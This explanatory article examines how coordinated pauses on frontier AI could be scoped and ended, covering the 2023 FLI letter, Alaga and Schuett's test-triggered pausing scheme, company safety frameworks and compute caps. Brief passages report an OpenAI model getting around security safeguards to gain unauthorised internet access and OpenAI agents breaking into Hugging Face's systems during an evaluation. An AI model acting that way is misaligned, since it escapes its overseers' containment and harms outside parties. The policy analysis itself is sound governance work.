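# Scope and resumption conditions of coordinated frontier AI pauses

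## What a pause on frontier AI is, and what its terms have to settle

A pause on frontier AI is a temporary stop to specified work on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In a coordinated pause, several developers or states observe the stop together. The idea became widely known in March 2023 through an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which collected more than 30,000 signatures. As of early December 2026, no full coordinated pause is on record; there have been only proposals and, during 2026, partial stops by companies acting alone.

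In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and pushback from President Trump as obstacles to a joint effort. Even without those obstacles, the parties would have to agree on what to stop, because developers do several kinds of work on a model and halting one kind can leave the rest running.

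### Where a pause can cut into a model's life

Model development starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of data and gains its basic capabilities. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) explains that this is the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Developers measure training compute, the total arithmetic used in training, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training produces a set of weights, the stored numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. A pause that takes effect before a new pretraining run begins holds back the next generation of models but doesn't affect existing ones.

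Post-training is further training after pretraining that shapes a model's behaviour and skills, often with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful actions. It can add a good deal of capability to a model whose pretraining finished months earlier, so a pause on pretraining alone would not stop developers from making existing models more capable.

Then the developer, sometimes with outside evaluators, tests what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Testing looks like the last thing a pause should interrupt, since it produces the evidence for restarting. But testing means running the model, and a capable model can do damage during a test. OpenAI paused the evaluation of highly capable models along with their training in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is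 AI development outpacing human control?*

Developers often use a model internally well before they release it. Staff use it to write code and run experiments, including some that contribute to its successor. Running a trained model, for staff or for customers, is called inference, and it uses the same kind of chips as training. A pause on release alone would still allow internal use, so a developer could keep using its unreleased model to build better ones.

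A developer releases a model either by giving customers access through its own servers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. It can later shut off access to its servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Which of these points matters most depends on what developers have already built. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes restrictions on training, post-training and inference. It adds that once dangerous systems exist, governance has to focus on inference, because limits on training come too late to prevent them. A pause drafted before such systems exist could therefore restrict the wrong activities a year later.

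Recent legislative proposals already treat each stage as a separate checkpoint. Under one that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined in November 2026, companies would complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. The government could block internal training and internal deployment as well as commercial release (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

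### Delay, pacing and prohibition

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, but Amodei's own word, "delayed", fits better because Anthropic changed only its own schedule, no competitor had to do anything, and smaller-scale internal research went on. Anthropic would also decide for itself when to restart. UA.News reported that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

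How much a six-week pretraining delay achieves depends on what one measures. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, looked instead at how much the delay would set back dangerous capabilities. The group's model put the setback at a median of two to three days if other research continues, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. The estimate comes from one model, from a group that wants a much longer stop, and Amodei expects the continuing research to make up only part of the lost time. Both men accept that research during a pretraining delay recovers some of the delay, but they differ over how much.

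Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats a pause as one form of pacing, which it defines as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level arrive. The first of its four options is a pause, meaning a temporary stop to improving frontier models, including those a company keeps to itself. The government could enforce this by making companies use all of their compute on inference for outside customers. Lowering the required share to 70 per cent would slow development instead of stopping it. Because a pause and a slowdown can differ only in the number a rule sets,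 it helps to check that number before considering what a proposal's backers call it.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy think tank, has one of the more permissive proposals. It wants the government to set thresholds for the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources towards safety work or towards spreading existing capabilities. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP's version of "pacing" and the AI Futures Project's version could therefore produce opposite results in the same year.

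Unlike a permanent ban, a pause has conditions for ending. Length doesn't reliably distinguish the two, because a pause can last for decades if its conditions are hard to meet. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from September 2025, shows how close they can be. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but one that would stay in force until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Whether the prohibition would ever end depends on who gets to declare a consensus, which the conditions do not specify.

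### The open letter of March 2023

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, wrote the 2023 letter in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter is a good example because it is short and most of its terms are explicit.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, asked all AI labs to immediately stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should step in and impose a moratorium.

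Much AI work could continue under the proposed pause. The signatories said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general, and they wanted research to turn to making existing systems more accurate, safe, interpretable and robust. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that systems already on the market could stay in use and that the request concerned only the "very small pool of actors" able to train such models.

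The letter also called for labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In parallel, developers were to work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarking of AI output, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. A policy brief followed in April. The seven recommendations reproduced from it in *FLI report* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) address many of the same topics. The letter had called for ways to track leaks of AI models, and the brief also called for measures to prevent them.

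The first problem is the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", because FLI had no way to measure the power of a model nobody had trained yet. In the FAQ, its staff restated the request as a pause on models "larger" than GPT-4. They later suggested that total training computation was a good proxy for power, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold", but they gave no figure for the threshold. Power, size and compute are different quantities, and a developer can improve a model without increasing either its size or the compute spent on pretraining.

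The letter is also unclear about post-training. Read literally, its pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would cover further training that made GPT-4 itself markedly more capable. But the letter encouraged labs to make their current best systems more accurate, and a more accurate model is often more capable.

The FAQ protected products already on the market. Neither the FAQ nor the letter dealt with models that a lab had finished training but not yet released. The letter's wording would have allowed a lab to launch a stronger model it had already trained in the second month of the pause. FLI also said nothing about internal use. That omission mattered little in 2023 because, as Amodei later observed, models could not yet act as agents in any coherent way. By 2026 developers were using their models to do AI research, so under the same omission much of the work a pause is meant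 to hold back could continue.

The weakest part of the FLI letter is its terms for ending the pause. Six months was a minimum, and FLI named nobody who could extend the pause or declare it over. FLI also wrote that labs should develop powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This is close to a resumption condition, but FLI never linked it to the six-month term. A lab could therefore have met the minimum term and restarted after six months with no protocols written, even though this would have defeated the purpose of the pause.

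FLI's staff wrote in the FAQ that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". In the same document, they answered the worry about foreign competitors by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That reassurance would not apply to a pause that lasted until the governance measures were finished.

The safety standard was unsettled too. The letter called for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial, but its footnote cites as legal precedent an international principle that AI systems should "not pose unreasonable safety risk", which is a much easier test to pass. Outside experts were to audit the protocols, but the letter did not name them, say who would appoint them, or give them the power to keep a lab from restarting. FLI's own historical example was clearer about who set the terms for restarting. After scientists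 halted experiments with recombinant DNA, the 1975 Asilomar conference prohibited some experiments and drew up rules for the others.

No lab tried these terms. At the end of May 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023) reported "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and said competition had intensified. The letter's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a six-month training pause would have worked.

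Amodei has since objected to the idea on other grounds. He argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had, whereas an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it applies less to the rest of FLI's list, since a legislature can set up a regulator or write a liability rule without a more capable model to study.

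### What AI companies' employees asked for in July 2026

Three years later, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

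For that reason, they asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause, and they named no threshold, date or duration. They left the decision about whether to slow development for later.

This helps explain how people with very different views could sign it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Amodei also signed, though he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, supported the effort but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

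IFP concluded that the statement's claim that companies are getting close to automating their research has empirical support, while its claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response rest more on qualitative argument. IFP also called the term "pacing" vague and listed questions the signatories had left open, including which research activities a limit should cover and what companies should do with the resources it frees.

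### The questions a pause agreement must answer

The 2023 letter and the 2026 statement leave largely the same terms for others to write. Drafters first have to decide whether to stop pretraining, all training, research that uses AI, or some combination, and above what measured level. They also have to decide when the pause begins. FLI wanted it to start immediately, while under a scheme by Alaga and Schuett it starts when a model fails a safety test.

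The terms also have to settle what happens to existing models. They could stay on sale, be used only inside the company, or be locked in storage, and each choice leaves a different amount of capability available.

The terms also have to specify what evidence would justify a restart, whether a date alone is enough, what happens if the date arrives before the evidence does, and who has the authority to judge that evidence. A developer that judges the evidence itself can restart quickly but may persuade nobody, while an outside body needs access to the developer's systems and a rule for settling disagreements among its members.

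These choices determine how much a pause costs and whether competitors can trust that it is being followed. In the AI Futures Project's version, all compute goes to outside customers, so companies can keep earning from their existing models and inspectors have a fairly simple condition to check. But the group points out that companies could still generate training data in advance and save it for the restart, and that their engineers could keep making inference more efficient. Preventing this would require restricting what people at the companies may work on, which would cost more and be much harder for rivals to verify.

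## Pauses that start when a model fails a safety test

Six months after the 2023 open letter, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposed starting a pause only when a frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop a biological weapon. All frontier developers would then stop related work until adequate safeguards were in place, and would stop again each time another model failed.

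In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent thought labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is much harder to say what such a pause would require of each company than to support the idea.

### From the test to the restart

Alaga and Schuett's scheme begins with tests of every frontier model, which the developer or an outside body can run. They do not specify what result counts as a failure. They want the bar for failure to be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want to avoid passing a dangerous model.

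When a model fails, its developer has to act on four fronts:

- **Development.** It halts training of the failed model, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and delays any scheduled runs. It also stops developing similar models.
- **Deployment.** It does not release the failed model or similar ones.
- **Access.** It restricts access to similar models it has already released. To keep that possible, participants would agree not to publish the weights of frontier models.
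- **Related research.** It stops publishing research that could help others build such a model. Alaga and Schuett think it should "arguably" stop doing the research as well, but they are less certain about that.

The other developers then need to hear about the failure from the company itself, a public announcement, or a third party such as an auditor. They stop developing and releasing similar models, restrict access to those already released, and hold back related publications.

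The list does not include internal use. Alaga and Schuett use "deployment" to mean making a model available to the public, so a company that learns of a rival's failure could apparently keep using its own similar model in-house. The developer of the failed model, however, must contain it, for instance by cutting it off from outside networks.

During the pause, this developer also protects the model against theft, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and prepares controls on its eventual release. A third party should probably oversee the investigation. The usual ways to make a model safer are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the developer has had to stop, so the scheme needs an exemption for safety training. Alaga and Schuett suggest a similar arrangement, in which developers do safety research with limited data and compute, and with a cap on how much capability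 this work may add.

Work restarts when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this threshold stricter than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. They don't specify the level and expect that whoever decides will need discretion. They also expect that if each company decides for itself, the others will want to restart before the company whose model failed.

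They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause and who ends it.

| Version | What holds developers to the pause | Who decides on the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Agreements with one shared auditor | The auditor |
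| Legal requirement | A regulator that can impose fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising and think the law should eventually require pauses. They note that a contract between developers is weaker because a company could pay the penalty and carry on.

### A worked example

Suppose three companies have joined the scheme. Developer A's new model fails a biology test. Developer B is halfway through training a model with about the same compute and design as A's, and also sells an earlier model. Developer C is not training anything comparable but sells a model it released a year ago.

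On a narrow reading, a "similar" model is one with roughly the same compute and design as A's, and "related research" covers only publications. On a broad reading, every model near the frontier, including older ones, is similar, and the research itself has to stop.

| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Stops training and releasing the failed model and its close variants; holds back related papers | Also stops its other frontier training, restricts access to its current products and halts related research |
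| **B** | Stops its training run and planned release; holds back related papers; keeps selling its earlier model | Also stops any other frontier training, restricts access to its earlier model and halts related research |
| **C** | Holds back related papers; keeps selling its model | Restricts access to its model, starts no frontier successor and halts related research |

B loses its training run on either reading, even though its own model has not failed a safety test. Alaga and Schuett relay other researchers' advice that developers prepare for this by lining up other projects for the idle chips and not promising release dates.

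The narrow reading would barely affect C, while the broad one could cut off its main source of income because someone else's model failed a test. Even under the broad reading, it is unclear what C would have to do, because "restrict access" could mean shutting the service down, admitting only vetted customers or blocking questions about biology.

### Which models count as similar

Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible ways to compare models. They leave the choice of measure and the cut-off to later research.

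Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a poor guide to any one capability. If B had removed virology papers from its training data, its model might be far less dangerous than A's despite using the same compute. Architecture and training data are better evidence of where a capability comes from, but developers tend to keep those details secret, and Alaga and Schuett advise competitors not to share commercially sensitive information because of antitrust law. An auditor with access to both companies would probably have to make the comparison.

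The auditor could instead give B's and C's models the test that A's model failed. A developer whose model also failed would have to stop anyway, so the similarity rule would add nothing in that case. The rule matters more for a model like B's, which might pass the test halfway through training and fail it a month later. To anticipate that, the auditor would need a general measure of how advanced a model is.

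OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure in late 2026, to be combined with other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity captures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Both are serious problems here, since A and B are different labs and better reasoning might be what makes A's model dangerous. Outsiders also cannot check the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

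Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a rule for an easier version of the problem. The company compares later versions of a model with the last one it fully assessed, looking at factors such as origin, size and benchmark performance. It repeats the full assessment before external release if the new version is materially more capable and the change could undermine the earlier finding that the risk was acceptable. One company can make this comparison because it knows how it built both versions, but B doesn't know how A built its model.

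After a model fails a safety test, a practical rule might require every developer with a training run above a set compute threshold to pause for a week or two while an auditor gives its model the same test. Developers whose models pass by a wide margin could resume training, with repeat tests as it continues. The rule would still depend on honest tests and would briefly delay some harmless projects, but no one would have to decide which models are "similar" to the failed one before acting.

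### Incentives to avoid or soften the tests

A developer that tests thoroughly is more likely to trigger a pause than one that tests carelessly. Alaga and Schuett warn that in the voluntary version, developers could, intentionally or not, run the tests in a way that keeps their models below the danger threshold. Developers could also train a model to pass without removing the danger, or skip the tests.

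Alaga and Schuett suggest several defences. Testers can use private questions, keep parts of their method secret and run long assessments that involve people at several stages. Whistleblower programmes would let employees report tests that their company skipped or rigged.

Someone also has to check that the model being sold is the one the auditor examined. OpenAI's documentation shows that auditors examined a different version of GPT-4 from the one the company released. An auditor could compare the two versions' answers to a secret set of questions, or a compute provider could check a digital fingerprint of the weights.

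Alaga and Schuett argue that the scheme also gives each developer a reason to invest in safety and share what it learns, because one company's failure stops everyone. But this only works if safety research is the easiest way to pass. If softening the test is easier, one developer has little reason to object when another does it, since an honest result would stop them both. This is a particular weakness of the contract version, in which developers monitor one another.

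Alaga and Schuett note that a leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to delay its competitors, while a company that is behind might trigger one to catch up. Which of them benefits depends on the pause's scope. On the broad reading, all three companies pause, so the leader keeps its lead. On the narrow reading, C can train towards A's level while A and B wait.

### Objections to the scheme

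Stopping a release is easier to justify than stopping training. A model that stays on its developer's servers can't help a member of the public make a weapon, and the developer may fall behind rivals if it halts training. Alaga and Schuett reply that further training would probably make a dangerous model more dangerous, and that even an unreleased model poses some risk through internal use, leaks or theft.

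Events have since strengthened that reply. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

Capabilities might also jump suddenly when a pause ends. If researchers keep improving their methods on small models, they can apply those improvements as soon as large training runs resume. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge this and say that the restrictions must slow capabilities research as well as deployment. That requirement is hard to reconcile with their uncertainty about whether related research should stop at all. If the jump is a serious risk, the scheme needs the broader reading of "related research", which is harder to enforce.

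Their argument about China is less convincing. Like FLI, they expected any pause to be too short for Chinese companies to catch up meaningfully, but their scheme sets no maximum length. They also pointed to US export controls on advanced chips.

Auditing is profitable, so other firms would probably compete with the shared auditor, and developers could then choose a lenient one. Alaga and Schuett consider a version with several auditors and accept that it would be hard to agree on a common danger threshold. An auditor that ordered a client to stop might also face a lawsuit over the lost revenue.

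Antitrust law is also an obstacle, because an agreement between competitors to stop work could be illegal in the US or the EU. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make separate commitments without discussing them, communicate through an auditor, or seek a narrow legal exemption. Separate commitments carry less legal risk but are easier to abandon. Alaga and Schuett say they had no empirical evidence for the benefits of coordinated pausing and relied on plausibility.

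### What developers' own frameworks say about stopping

Some of this scheme already exists inside individual companies. Twenty companies eventually joined the commitments from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, agreeing to publish policies on how they test for and handle severe risks. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each policy applies only to the company that wrote it, so a failed test at one developer does not oblige another to stop.

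In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve for SaferAI, an AI risk management group. One of their 65 criteria was a policy "to put development on hold" when a company cannot meet its own safeguard requirements. They looked for a commitment to pause until the safeguards are sufficient, a process for pausing before the risk becomes unacceptable, and a process for withdrawing a model already in use. One researcher gave the initial scores on this criterion, and two others reviewed them.

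| Score for the hold policy | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
| 0% | Cohere |

A score of 50 per cent means a company covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. The grades are based on what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and they involve judgement. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework.

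The scores are also of limited use for comparing the scope of pauses, because the criterion accepts a commitment to pause development "and/or" deployment. Two companies could earn the same score even if one would stop training and the other would only withhold a release. The reasons behind the scores are more useful.

In the versions that Stelling and colleagues graded, three companies made a fairly clear promise to stop development. OpenAI would "halt further development" of models at its critical capability level, but it did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic would pause training more capable models and, as a last resort, withdraw a model. Meta would stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the promise might not cover a dangerous model if other models could enable the same scenario.

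xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The 50 per cent looks generous, given that the graders meant to mark down optional language.

Google DeepMind comes closest to a policy of withholding release without stopping development. It published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, after Stelling and colleagues had graded version 3.0. If a model could help someone misuse biology, the company requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment, but not before internal deployment or further development. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, the company also requires safeguards before "high-risk internal deployment", but not before further development.

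Google DeepMind sets a security condition for continued development, but it can meet that condition by judging its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. If A followed this policy, the failed biology test would delay its launch, but A could keep training as long as it considered the weights secure. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the revision, calls it an improvement overall but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement.

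Two of the highest scores are also out of date or may soon be. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with one that no longer includes a pledge to pause on its own. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). That month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

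Alaga and Schuett had asked for company policies to specify how paused work would resume. Stelling and colleagues did not grade this separately, and assumed in their criterion that a pause lasts until the safeguards are sufficient. In the versions they examined, OpenAI's leadership had the final say, including on whether to accept the remaining risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, made the final decision. Each company would therefore decide for itself whether it was safe to resume after a pause.

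OpenAI described a more structured process in November 2026. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions. The process gives a withheld model a route to release, but it is less clear what OpenAI would require before restarting a halted training run.

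Several companies also reserve the right to take their competitors' behaviour into account. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available. These clauses are understandable, because a company that kept to a fixed standard alone could lose business to less careful rivals. But they can make one developer's carelessness a reason for the others to continue, whereas under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme, one developer's failed test would oblige the others to stop.

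## Limits on training runs

A pause triggered by a failed test starts only after a developer has built a model that fails. A limit on training runs can apply earlier, because developers know roughly how much compute a run will take beforehand. It also avoids the argument over which models are "similar" to a failed one, since it covers every run above a set size. But nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before training it, so the limit has to use a stand-in, usually training compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits partly on perplexity.

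### How a compute cap works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are made up of parameters, the individual numbers that training adjusts. A common rule of thumb is that the number of operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

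Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developer chooses both numbers in advance, so a regulator could check the estimate before the run and later compare it with how many chips ran and for how long. For models that use only part of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the part in use.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty built around a compute cap. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wanted to show what a prohibition like the one in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement could look like in practice. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these rules:

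| Total training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval or monitoring |

The 100-billion-parameter run is at six times the prohibition threshold. To comply, its developer would have to cut the training text from 10 trillion tokens to about 1.7 trillion, or shrink the model.

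Companies had already exceeded this cap by 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI, but no developer could repeat a training run of that size. The drafters set the cap low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a cap that is too high could do enormous harm. Negotiators could change the figures, as could the coalition once the treaty was in force. A cap on size alone would also block harmless large models unless the drafters added exceptions.

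The coalition would enforce the cap mainly by controlling AI chips. It would locate existing chips, track new ones, and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Even with this ban, someone with a small unmonitored cluster could carry out a training run that should have had approval, but could not realistically carry out a prohibited one with today's chips. As a rough calculation, if each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that during training, sixteen chips would reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴.

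*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a similar system called a "Compute Pause Button". It proposes building limits into the chips themselves, tracking chips from factory to user, and restricting their production and export. It acknowledges that some of these mechanisms, particularly those that need modified hardware, are not ready to use.

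Regulatory proposals often cite thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) for a cluster of chips. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. Crossing either threshold would bring closer scrutiny, whereas the treaty forbids crossing its upper limit. The 100-billion-parameter run would fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

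Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer compute to dangerous-capability tests as the trigger for a pause because tests can only find the dangers that testers know to look for. They acknowledge that compute is an indirect proxy for risk.

### What the count should include

A developer could train a model to just under the cap, stop, and call the next stage a new run. To prevent this, the authorities would have to count all the compute used to develop a model, including any used for earlier models it was built from.

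Post-training raises the same problem. Suppose a company has a model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and wants to add a reinforcement learning run of 5 × 10²² FLOP. The new run would need approval if counted alone, but adding it to the original training would put the model even further over the treaty's cap, so the company could not do it at all. Counting the two together would also block post-training meant to make the model safer. Drafters could avoid both outcomes by giving post-training its own, lower limit.

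They would also have to decide what to count in reinforcement learning, where the model first generates many attempts at a task, then learns from some of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the model generates ten tokens for each one it trains on, the total is 26 operations per parameter for every token used in training. A rule that ignored generation would count only six of those 26.

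Inspectors could easily overlook a company generating attempts for a model to train on, because chip monitoring under the treaty starts by distinguishing training from inference, and generating attempts is inference. An inspector who saw only chip activity might conclude that the company was serving customers.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed cap

A compute cap restricts one input to AI progress. Better training methods and data let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so the models that can be trained under a fixed cap become more capable every year.

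Suppose a dangerous capability would take K times more compute than the cap allows, using today's methods. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, the requirement after t years is K divided by aᵗ. It falls to the level of the cap when aᵗ equals K, which gives

t = ln K / ln a

| Annual efficiency gain (a) | Years until a tenfold shortfall closes | Years until a hundredfold shortfall closes |
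|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 2.6 |

These rates are assumptions chosen to show how much the answer depends on them. K is just as uncertain, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, but mistakes about K have a fairly small effect. At a threefold annual gain, the cap lasts only about eight months longer if the true shortfall is 200-fold instead of 100-fold.

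The pause could also slow this rate by preventing researchers from testing ideas in large runs. But Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027. If efficiency rose thirtyfold per year, a hundredfold shortfall would close in about 16 months.

A cap on compute still removes a large part of the combined growth from more compute and better methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an Epoch AI figure that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. The growth rates of compute and efficiency multiply, so their contributions can be compared in orders of magnitude. On that measure, stopping the growth in compute would remove about 58 per cent of the combined growth if efficiency improved threefold a year, and about 46 per cent if it improved sixfold.

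Scher and colleagues also want to restrict some research, partly for this reason. If their restrictions cut the annual efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold shortfall would last more than eleven years instead of about four. That depends on whether governments can slow research that much, and a limit on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips.

The authorities could also lower the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise it, tracking performance on a broad set of capability tests. When a model matched earlier performance with less compute, the panel would adjust the cap, keeping a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can already update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full parliamentary vote.

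This method can only respond to efficiency gains that someone has already achieved and disclosed. A company that found a much better training method would have a reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would lower the company's own limit.

Lowering the cap also makes it harder to enforce. If training efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²² after 4.2 years to keep capabilities level. Under the earlier assumptions, someone with 16 chips could complete a run of that size in under three weeks. The authorities would then have to monitor much smaller clusters or accept rising capabilities.

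### Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity

A limit on the result of pretraining would not weaken in the same way, because a new method that improved a model would move it closer to the limit even without extra compute. This is the main attraction of Pachocki's proposal, published on 22 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to report their models' perplexity and to agree on common limits based on it "and other measurements".

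To calculate the score, a developer gives the model a text that it did not see in training. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average penalty for the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gives to each correct token. Perplexity is e raised to this average, the log-perplexity. A model that always predicted the correct next token with complete certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero.

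OpenAI reported values measured on its internal codebase. The table below converts them, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual. The last column is a geometric average.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.2 | above 45% |
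| Model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

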